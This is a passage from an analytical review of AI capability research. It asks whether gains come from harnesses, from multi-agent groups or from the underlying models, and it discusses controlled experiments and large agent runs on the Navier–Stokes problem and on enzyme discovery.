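Harnesses that people helped to design did much better. With Claude Opus 5, a harness called Tycho scored 100 on every public game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built and revised for itself averaged 40 on twenty of the same games. The comparison is imperfect because Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose between versions. But Lehmann and Vahdati note that Tycho and similar systems keep the complete record of play available to the model, whereas Opus 5's own harnesses relied mainly on code written beforehand and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game.

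The researchers also had some models play through harnesses that other models had built. Sol's harnesses were good, but they did not help two weaker models, Terra and Luna. Sol itself, though a strong player, scored close to zero in the poor harnesses that Claude Sonnet had built.

### Whether a harness adds ability or reveals it

A harness that raises a model's success rate might reveal an ability, by making the model succeed reliably at tasks it could already solve occasionally. Or it might add one, by making tasks solvable that the model would otherwise fail however often it tried. Repeated attempts can help to separate these. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from them include at least one success is

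$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. If the plain harness catches up as $k$ grows, the better harness mostly revealed ability the model already had. If the gap remains, the better harness probably added some ability, although the model may succeed with the plain harness too rarely for the sample to show it.

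Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied this test to harnesses that Claude Opus 5 wrote for smaller models. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from the facts of a case, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25 points. But over 64 attempts, the model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in the old harness and 56 in the new one, gaining seven cases and losing four. Of the 25 points, 21 came from cases the model could already solve sometimes, so the harness here mainly revealed ability the model already had.

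One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, is a clear exception. It concerns the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the passage about the producer, George Litto. The new harness searched instead for what the first search had revealed. It found the passage 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. The system gained an ability, although the model could presumably have answered all along if shown the passage.

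Such cases were too rare to change the overall result on hard questions. In 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of those questions in the old harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% in the old harness.

A harness can also contain knowledge from whoever wrote it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, and many of these combinations beat the stronger GPT-5.4 without a harness. Part of the improvement may come from the models that wrote the harnesses.

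### Training a model on its harness's work

Researchers can train a model to test whether it can learn to work without its harness. Success would show that a model of that size can have the ability, but it wouldn't prove that the original model had it, because training changes the weights. Two studies from autumn 2026 got opposite results.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that solved about 31% of a set of competition problems on its own. It solved 43.6% with their largest harness, which had the model write 64 solutions and combined them in three rounds, for 85 calls in all. They then trained the same model to reproduce such a process in a single output, but its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

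In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on spreadsheets, app tasks and chemistry. The model averaged 23.3% in a minimal harness with one tool and 41.7% in a specialised harness. GPT-5.6 Sol then corrected Qwen's steps according to the specialised harness's guidance, and after training on these corrections Qwen scored 44.3% in the minimal harness. Copying a stronger model does not fully explain the improvement. In chemistry, training on Sol's own solutions left the score at 12%, and corrections made without the guidance gave 11%, while corrections made with it gave 30%.

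The results probably conflict because the two harnesses supplied different things. Ye and colleagues' harness mostly supplied procedures that a trained agent can carry out one step at a time, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it and checking it afterwards. In chemistry, the harness also held specialist knowledge and a program for checking molecules, and the trained model still scored lower than the harness, at 30% against 38%. Gai and colleagues' harness supplied 85 calls' worth of computing, which a small model could not fit into one output.

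Gai and colleagues also prove that a harness can add ability in a strict sense. They consider the problem of deciding whether any route leads from one given place to another on a map of $N$ places joined by one-way roads.

1. The model has only to look up whether a road runs directly from one place to the next.
2. A harness can ask this up to $N^2$ times, keep a list of the places it has reached, and get the right answer for every map.
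3. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers. If it answers at once, or after reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.
4. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, and if they are right, no such transformer can solve the problem for every map.

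The proof depends on the limit on reasoning. In one of the arithmetic experiments, which needed up to 20 steps, a small network matched its harness once it had learned to write out 19 steps. The theorem shows that a long computation needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, whether in the model's own output or in a harness. It doesn't show that today's models need a harness for such problems, because they write far more than a logarithmic amount.

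### Whether newer models need less harness

Elaborate harnesses seem to matter less for stronger models in programming. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares OpenCode, a full coding product, with a minimal harness on a standard set of software repairs. OpenCode's advantage was about six points with Qwen3-Max and 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a harness like Tycho to reach 100 on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones with little more than its own memory. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, Astra scored slightly lower with harnesses it built for itself, between 92.6 and 97.6, though on different games.

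Sometimes a harness stops helping. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, a harness that Ye and colleagues developed for Qwen3.5-9B raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 75.0% to 91.1% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 96.4% to 94.6%. The drop is only one scenario out of 56, so it is weak evidence of harm. In chemistry, the corresponding harness still raised Sol's score from 50% to 66%, probably because it supplied knowledge and a checking program that Sol didn't have.

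*Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a clearer case of interference. A model that had learned from its harness could compare possible criminal charges by itself. When the researchers reattached the harness, it retrieved similar cases that pointed to obvious but wrong charges, and those cases displaced the model's own reasoning. A harness built for one model can also lower the performance of another model of the same generation. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tests harnesses for software security, and one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points.

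Very weak models may not benefit either. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) finds no gain for three models whose plans were poor to begin with, and Ye and colleagues found that running Qwen3.5-9B in Claude Code lowered its average from 23.3% to 15.9%. An elaborate harness may therefore help most when a model is good enough to use it but can't yet do the task reliably. The trend is also hard to measure. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of very small models, shows that the advantage can appear to rise, fall or stay level as models get larger, depending on the baseline.

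*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that the parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but that any task longer than the context window still needs some harness. Astra's results fit this pattern, since it did not need an elaborate strategy but lost more than a third of its score without its earlier reasoning. This supports a modest harness claim, that strong models need memory and access to the world, more than the claim that they need engineers to design their working methods.

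### What checkable tasks leave out

Every task in these experiments has a correct answer or a definite goal, and many of the harnesses depend on that. ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that refinement works reliably where the model knows the subject and the task provides feedback that a program can check. Choosing a research question or drafting a policy provides no such feedback, so a loop of criticism and revision might only make a bad answer more polished.

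Gains can fail to transfer even between checkable tasks. Kim and colleagues moved their text-classification harness to three new datasets, where its solve rate over 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the plain harness's. On a set of bank customers' questions, it let the model give several labels where only one was allowed, a behavior carried over from the legal cases, in which a defendant can face several charges.

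Benchmarks could also understate the value of a harness. An Olympiad problem or a short game ends quickly, while a research project can last for months and produce far more material than any context window holds, so memory may matter more there than in any of these tests.

The human comparisons are limited too. The Olympiad is for high-school students, and the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. With its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. That is superhuman by one narrow measure, in games that ARC Prize describes as closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. To test the harness claim on open-ended work, researchers would have to give the same model two harnesses for a long project and have experts judge the results without knowing which harness produced them,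 which none of these studies did.

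## Experiments that change how many agents there are and how they are organised

Researchers can test groups much as they test harnesses. They keep the model and its tools fixed, change how many agents there are or how they communicate, and compare the scores. But ten agents usually write much more text than one, and a single agent also improves when it can reason for longer. To measure what the group itself adds, a study needs matched compute, which means giving the single agent and the group the same total amount of computation.

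### One agent against four kinds of group

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of group:

- *Independent*: the agents don't communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
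- *Centralised*: an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and can order further rounds of work.
- *Decentralised*: the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, but they can also send messages to each other.

These are the average success rates for three of the five arrangements:

| Task | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
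|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. In one run, the first agent looked at regulation and news, the second at company filings and the third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. The centralised group scored 80.8% higher than the single agent in relative terms.

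All four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and craft the wall. The centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning. Decentralised groups scored slightly higher than a single agent at web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%).

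Mistakes also spread differently. In an independent group, nothing stops one agent's error from reaching the final output, while an orchestrator can catch it first. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent groups and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from records of the runs, rather than the number of wrong answers. By their count, groups failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The independent groups were also a rather weak comparison, because they didn't take a vote. More communication also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 12.4% of hybrid runs but only 1.8% of centralised ones.

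The study also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much work as before. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. In office work, however, decentralised groups improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks. The statistical relationship behind the rule also becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

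Compute was probably not equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that single agents achieved about three times as much success per token as centralised groups, with nearly the same overall success rate, which implies that the centralised groups used about three times as many tokens. The losses in Minecraft are still convincing, because the groups did worse with at least as much compute. The gains in finance may be due partly to the extra tokens.

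### Groups as a way to spend more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a group in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 gave searches to other agents running Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. On the company's own research tests, the group outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by dividing the question into smaller tasks, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

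Anthropic did not match compute between the single agent and the group. In its data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and groups use about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says groups "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The 90.2% gain was measured on a different test, so we can't use these percentages to work out how much of it came from using more tokens.

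A single agent can't always use a budget four times as large, because its context window fills up, though a harness with good memory can partly make up for this. A group clearly adds speed. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions by running searches at the same time.

A later Anthropic experiment, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), allows a better comparison of token use. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

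The coordinating group looks about three times as productive per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents weren't told to look. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable if only flaws in the core code count. Only 12 flaws turned up under both methods, so coordination seems to have changed which flaws the agents found more than how efficiently they found them. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment doesn't show what one agent would have found with 27 million tokens.

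The extra work of coordination can also be measured directly. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that when agents build an app together, token use per agent is lowest in a group of about eight. In larger groups, each agent uses more tokens, and the total keeps growing. This result concerns only token use, and a group of 20 might still build something that a group of eight would not.

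### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make the unusually strong claim that they have demonstrated a "multi-agent advantage", a solution to a problem that no single-agent system can solve. The problem is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

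Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. A call to the model receives the current position and has to produce only the next move and the new position.
2. The harness discards outputs with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other answer.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

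Suppose each call is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If $p$ is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives only about a one in three chance of completing all million moves correctly. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99%. The formula assumes that the calls make errors independently, so MAKER tries to discard outputs that could share a fault. MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

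MAKER's result is good evidence for the harness claim but not for the aggregate claim. The comparison doesn't match compute, because the single agent has to produce every move in one output, which can't contain nearly as much text as MAKER's millions of calls. MAKER's "agents" are also brief model calls that each do one step and stop. A single instance that cleared its context after each move and counted its own votes would do almost the same thing.

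Meyerson and colleagues also define the steps in advance, but in research, deciding on the steps is often the hard part. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long task reliably.

### When each agent knows something different

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) reports an experiment at NTT Research, the American research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Each agent in a group received a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the group had to identify the country. In one version, agents running GPT-4o exchanged messages in pairs. Their average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Shaw's summary for NTT, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, adds that the groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents and that larger groups used more tokens. The largest groups therefore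 did worse than the group of 16 despite using more compute.

The decline happened because groups split into camps more often as they grew, even though they agreed on the wrong country less often. In one game the flag was France's. Four agents did not have enough evidence between them, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag also has red and white stripes, so a piece showing only those colours could come from either flag. With 64 agents, there were enough of these pieces for supporters of Peru to keep confirming each other's guess.

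Instructions about how to treat other agents' opinions also made a large difference. When every agent could see all the others' guesses, better instructions raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%. But when agents talked in pairs, accuracy fell if the instructions encouraged them to rely too strongly on each other.

The Flag Game doesn't compare a group with a single agent that has the same information, because no agent sees the whole flag. Anthropic made that comparison with a type of test psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and together these facts favour the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most of the Claude models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36%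 of the time, which is worse than chance, but groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time.

Anthropic didn't match compute here either, but four agents discussing a decision would normally use more than one agent making it alone. Dividing the information made the decision worse, much as it does in human committees, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A group may still be the only option if the facts can't all go into one context, for instance because they belong to different companies.

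### Mixed teams and the choice of a leader

Copies of one model often make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting to build a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents had to make something impressive, and more than half built a compiler or a program for rendering 3D images. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

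One remedy is to combine different models. In a version of the Flag Game where all the agents could see each other's guesses, the best teams of eight included both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Alone, the two models were about equally accurate, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually matched the piece of flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag didn't match the piece. A mixed team could therefore correct some errors that a team of copies would share.

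Pavlova and Tanaka also tried a manager that received the agents' reports but saw no part of the flag. With the same agents reporting, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%. The best combination was a GPT-5.4 manager with GPT-4o observers. No model was best in every role, because an all-GPT-4o team did better when agents talked in pairs, and an all-GPT-5.4 team did better when every agent could see all the guesses.

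Kim and colleagues got a different result for leaders. In web research, using strong models as searchers mattered more than using one as the orchestrator. With Claude models, a weak orchestrator in charge of strong searchers did better than an all-strong group, at 42% against 32%, though similar mixtures of OpenAI or Google models did worse. The two findings can both be right, because the manager in the Flag Game alone combines the evidence, while in web research much of the difficulty lies in finding it.

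Mixing models can also just replace a strong agent with a weaker one. In a test of 13 mixtures, Kim and colleagues found that centralised mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixtures gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members. So the evidence for mixed teams is strongest where the models are similarly good but make different errors, as in the Flag Game. None of these comparisons shows that a mixed team beats its best member when that member has the whole team's budget.

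How people tell the agents to organise themselves may matter less. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had to form their own teams, some got fixed roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The choice of structure made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model clearly affected how the agents worked together, though. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made conflicting changes to the same files, then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still got most of its changes into the final product. This fits Mollick's view that models are learning to organise work without a human design. But the experiment had no single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether better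 cooperation made the groups more capable than one agent.

### Markets in place of managers

Agents could also coordinate by trading. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), an agent buys a partly finished task at auction, does some work on it and sells it to the next agent. An agent that improves the task can sell it for more, so agents can earn more for useful work without a manager having to judge it. But an agent's profit has to cover its computing costs. In the experiments, agents could make enough profit if competition between them was imperfect, as it is when they have similar abilities but different costs, prompts and methods.

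This shows that a chain of trading agents can pay for itself, but not that it can outperform one agent with the same budget. Ordinary markets may also work less well for AI agents than for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economics experiments in which buyers and sellers call out prices until they agree to trade. When people trade this way, prices soon settle near the level where supply equals demand, but with language models they settled more slowly or not at all, so the traders made less of the possible gains from trade. The models' trading behaviour also varied widely between model families and between buyers and sellers.

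### Several voices in one model

A single model's reasoning can resemble a group discussion. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) is the basis for Evans and colleagues' point that models argue with themselves. One of its experiments tested whether this helps. Before training some models for accuracy, the researchers trained them on reasoning written as a dialogue. These models then improved substantially faster than models first trained on a monologue, and faster than models with no such preparation.

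The comparison with a monologue makes it less likely that the models improved just from seeing more examples of reasoning. Something about questioning and answering seems to help. But a model can write a dialogue without containing several minds, as a novelist can. The experiment also doesn't show whether separate agents would do even better.

The comparison between one agent and many is less clear than it sounds. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent if one instance does everything in one loop, however much it criticises its own work. By that definition, a model that simulates five disagreeing experts is still one agent, and five copies of a model are a group even if they agree about everything. Many of the experiments may therefore be comparing two ways to organise a debate.

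Voices in a single agent's output can refer to everything written so far, so no information is lost by summarising it in messages. But they have to take turns and share a context window, and one voice's mistake is immediately visible to the others, which may build on it. Separate agents can work at the same time and follow a line of thought without seeing each other's mistakes. An internal debate also uses tokens, so a fair test would give the single agent enough tokens to hold one.

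### Naam's case that more agents mainly buy speed

Naam's conclusion that extra agents add speed more than ability rests on a comparison of two kinds of curve. The first shows how much performance on harder problems rose in experiments as researchers added agents. The second shows the gains that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit, then compares the gains from adding more agents, up to 100 in one chart and a billion in another. The experimental curves flatten much sooner. When Naam extends them to a billion agents, their gains are orders of magnitude smaller than those the forecasts assume.

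Each curve is scaled to its own first gain, so the charts show how quickly the benefit of extra agents shrinks, but not how large it is at first. Extending the curves to a billion agents is also very speculative, because a new way for agents to cooperate could change the curve long before that point. Naam leaves open whether groups can produce the new ideas that AI research may need.

Epoch AI is more optimistic and argues that parallel instances help models solve harder tasks as well as saving time. It cites Anthropic's 90.2% gain, but this can't settle the disagreement because the group used far more tokens than the single agent. Kim and colleagues' finance results are better evidence against Naam's view, since groups completed many more tasks than single agents did. Their Minecraft results support Naam, but also suggest that a task's structure matters more than its difficulty.

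The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, argued in its introduction that diminishing returns to groups may not matter much, because the underlying models keep improving at a steady and impressive rate. Anthropic's experiments give this some support. In the search for security flaws, agents running Mythos Preview found 266, while agents running Opus 4.8 in the same arrangement found 41, although the two runs may not have used equal numbers of tokens. In the 2025 research system, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7.

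Smith's point makes Naam's argument less important for predicting when AI will become superhuman, but it doesn't support the aggregate claim, because if better models bring most of the progress, a single agent benefits too. The hidden-profile test suggests that groups may sometimes benefit more. Mythos 5 groups still did worse than the single agent, but they came much closer to it than groups of other models did.

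### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies shows a collective solving a problem that its best member could not solve with the same compute. Kim and colleagues come closest, but even with equal budgets, their success rates would not show this, because a rise from 35% to 63% could consist entirely of tasks that a lone agent would have solved on its second or third attempt.

A better experiment would give the strongest agent the whole group's token budget, tools and information, and enough time to use them. Researchers would run both many times on each task and look for tasks that the group sometimes solves but the agent never does. The most promising candidates are probably mixed teams working on problems too large for any one context window.

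## What large agent runs in mathematics and biology show

The controlled experiments used short tasks with known answers. The largest agent runs of 2026 attempted open problems in mathematics and biology, and some succeeded, but they had no control group. When 10,000 agents prove a theorem, we learn that this combination of model, harness, agents and people was enough, but not what one agent with the same budget would have done. The best available evidence about which part mattered comes from the details of each run and from similar results reached in other ways.

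### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In their solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

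OpenAI had been training the model used in the run only since 28 August 2026, and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group.

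OpenAI's staff made several decisions that shaped the search:

1. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, so that some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down.
2. They added easier problems. One asked the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, for a fluid with no outside force.
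3. They concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received prompts of this kind.

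That group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached its proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". This fits the token counts, since the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI reports for all the problems together would cost about $15 million at Astra's public price, and the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million.

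The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel. Most of their output therefore went into their own work, though a few of the messages may still have been decisive.

Multiplying agents by hours gives a rough estimate of how long one instance would have needed. On the Euler problem, a hundred agents worked for 50 hours, a total of 5,000 hours, which one instance could match in about seven months. On Navier–Stokes, ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, a total of about a century, though by Amdahl's formula a lone agent would need far less time if much of the work had to happen in sequence. A lone agent could therefore plausibly have solved the Euler problem, but Navier–Stokes may have needed a group to finish in any useful time.

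### Why the run can't separate the model from the group

The model and the number of agents changed together. A better model raises each attempt's chance of success, and more agents make more attempts, so the formula for repeated attempts fits either explanation. Separating the two explanations would take at least two more runs with the same budget, one with 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra and one with a single agent running the new model, but OpenAI reports neither.

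The step from 100 agents on Euler to 10,000 on Navier–Stokes does not isolate the effect of group size, because the problem was different, the agents had the Euler solution to start from, and OpenAI changed the model partway through. The result is also compatible with Naam's view that extra agents mainly add speed, since a group can save years on work that a single agent could also do.

In the repeated-attempts formula, a perfect checker picks the correct answer out of thousands of wrong ones. Here the agents found the proof before the whole of it was formally checked, so they must have been able to recognise a promising argument without that check. That ability could come from the model or from the agents' reviews of each other's work. People also took part in the verification. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that humans have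 to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the one mathematicians set out to prove.

The agents also had a good starting point in published human work. Quanta reports that OpenAI relied heavily on a method by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a singular flow out of infinitely many smooth layers. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower parts of the flow amplify exponentially so that it takes over just in time for the next layer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities this way, but the outside force they needed became rough when they combined the layers. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the agents still had to repair that part of the construction, which was a major achievement even though the central idea came from people.

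### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using the same method. With help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's, they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. They had a Lean-checked version by 22 August and released the work hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved that result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

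Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model could have learned from the drafts the pair had put into Codex, but said he didn't know. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. At first the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science reported later in September that OpenAI had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months. How the company proposed to treat Alpöge is also disputed. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit but apologises for one remark.

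If the drafts did help, some of the group's apparent ability came from two mathematicians who were not part of it. Even if they didn't, the rumour helped by suggesting that AI could solve problems of this kind, and it prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on them.

### The same equations without an outside force

Eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents finished, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. Zero counts as a smooth force, so their theorem also covers the version OpenAI solved. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a proof for the unforced Euler equations.

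Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the unforced Navier–Stokes proof as the product of "heavy AI usage". Unlike the layered construction, the proof starts with a computed, approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao calls this approach one of the expected paths to the result.

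The November result shows that a collaboration led by experts, and not only OpenAI's arrangement, could solve a problem of this difficulty. It doesn't establish that two mathematicians with AI tools outdid 10,000 agents, because "heavy AI usage" could mean a few assistants or thousands of agents, and Tao gives no number. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had about two and a half more months, during which AI improved and OpenAI published its own proofs.

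A group of agents can evidently prove a theorem without much help, but the two Euler proofs suggest that other mathematicians may still need people to rewrite the proof before they can understand why the theorem is true. OpenAI's agents had already solved the unforced problem in September, so the later proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu did not settle a new question. But Tao describes the later proof as human-readable and ranks it as the best digested of the November results, whereas Buckmaster had called one of his own earlier joint papers "AI slop".

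### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

No program can confirm a discovery in biology the way Lean confirms a proof. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a 21-hour search of DNA databases by about 950 agents, which worked with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had instances of Claude Code survey 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins in a search concerning reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Researchers usually look for new enzyme systems with software that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it can miss anything unexpected. A human expert might notice an oddity but can't read billions of sequences. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to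 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. In laboratory work, the repeated units were highly active during infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

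This run provides the best direct evidence of whether an ability lay in the model, the harness or the group. Records of the agents' sessions show that Claude found the family by reading the DNA itself and noticing unusual repeats. Yoon and colleagues traced this noticing to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The crucial recognition therefore seems to have happened inside the model, while the harness gave it access to the databases and the group let it examine far more sequences. The 950 agents ran for 21 hours, and a single agent could have worked the same total hours in a little over two years.

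The claim that the agents worked almost alone is harder to assess. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that the team there had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research. The team had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

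Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen expert, did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Yoon and colleagues' own paper shows some guidance. The researchers chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, which ruled out most of biology before the first agent started. Human scientists also did all the laboratory work.

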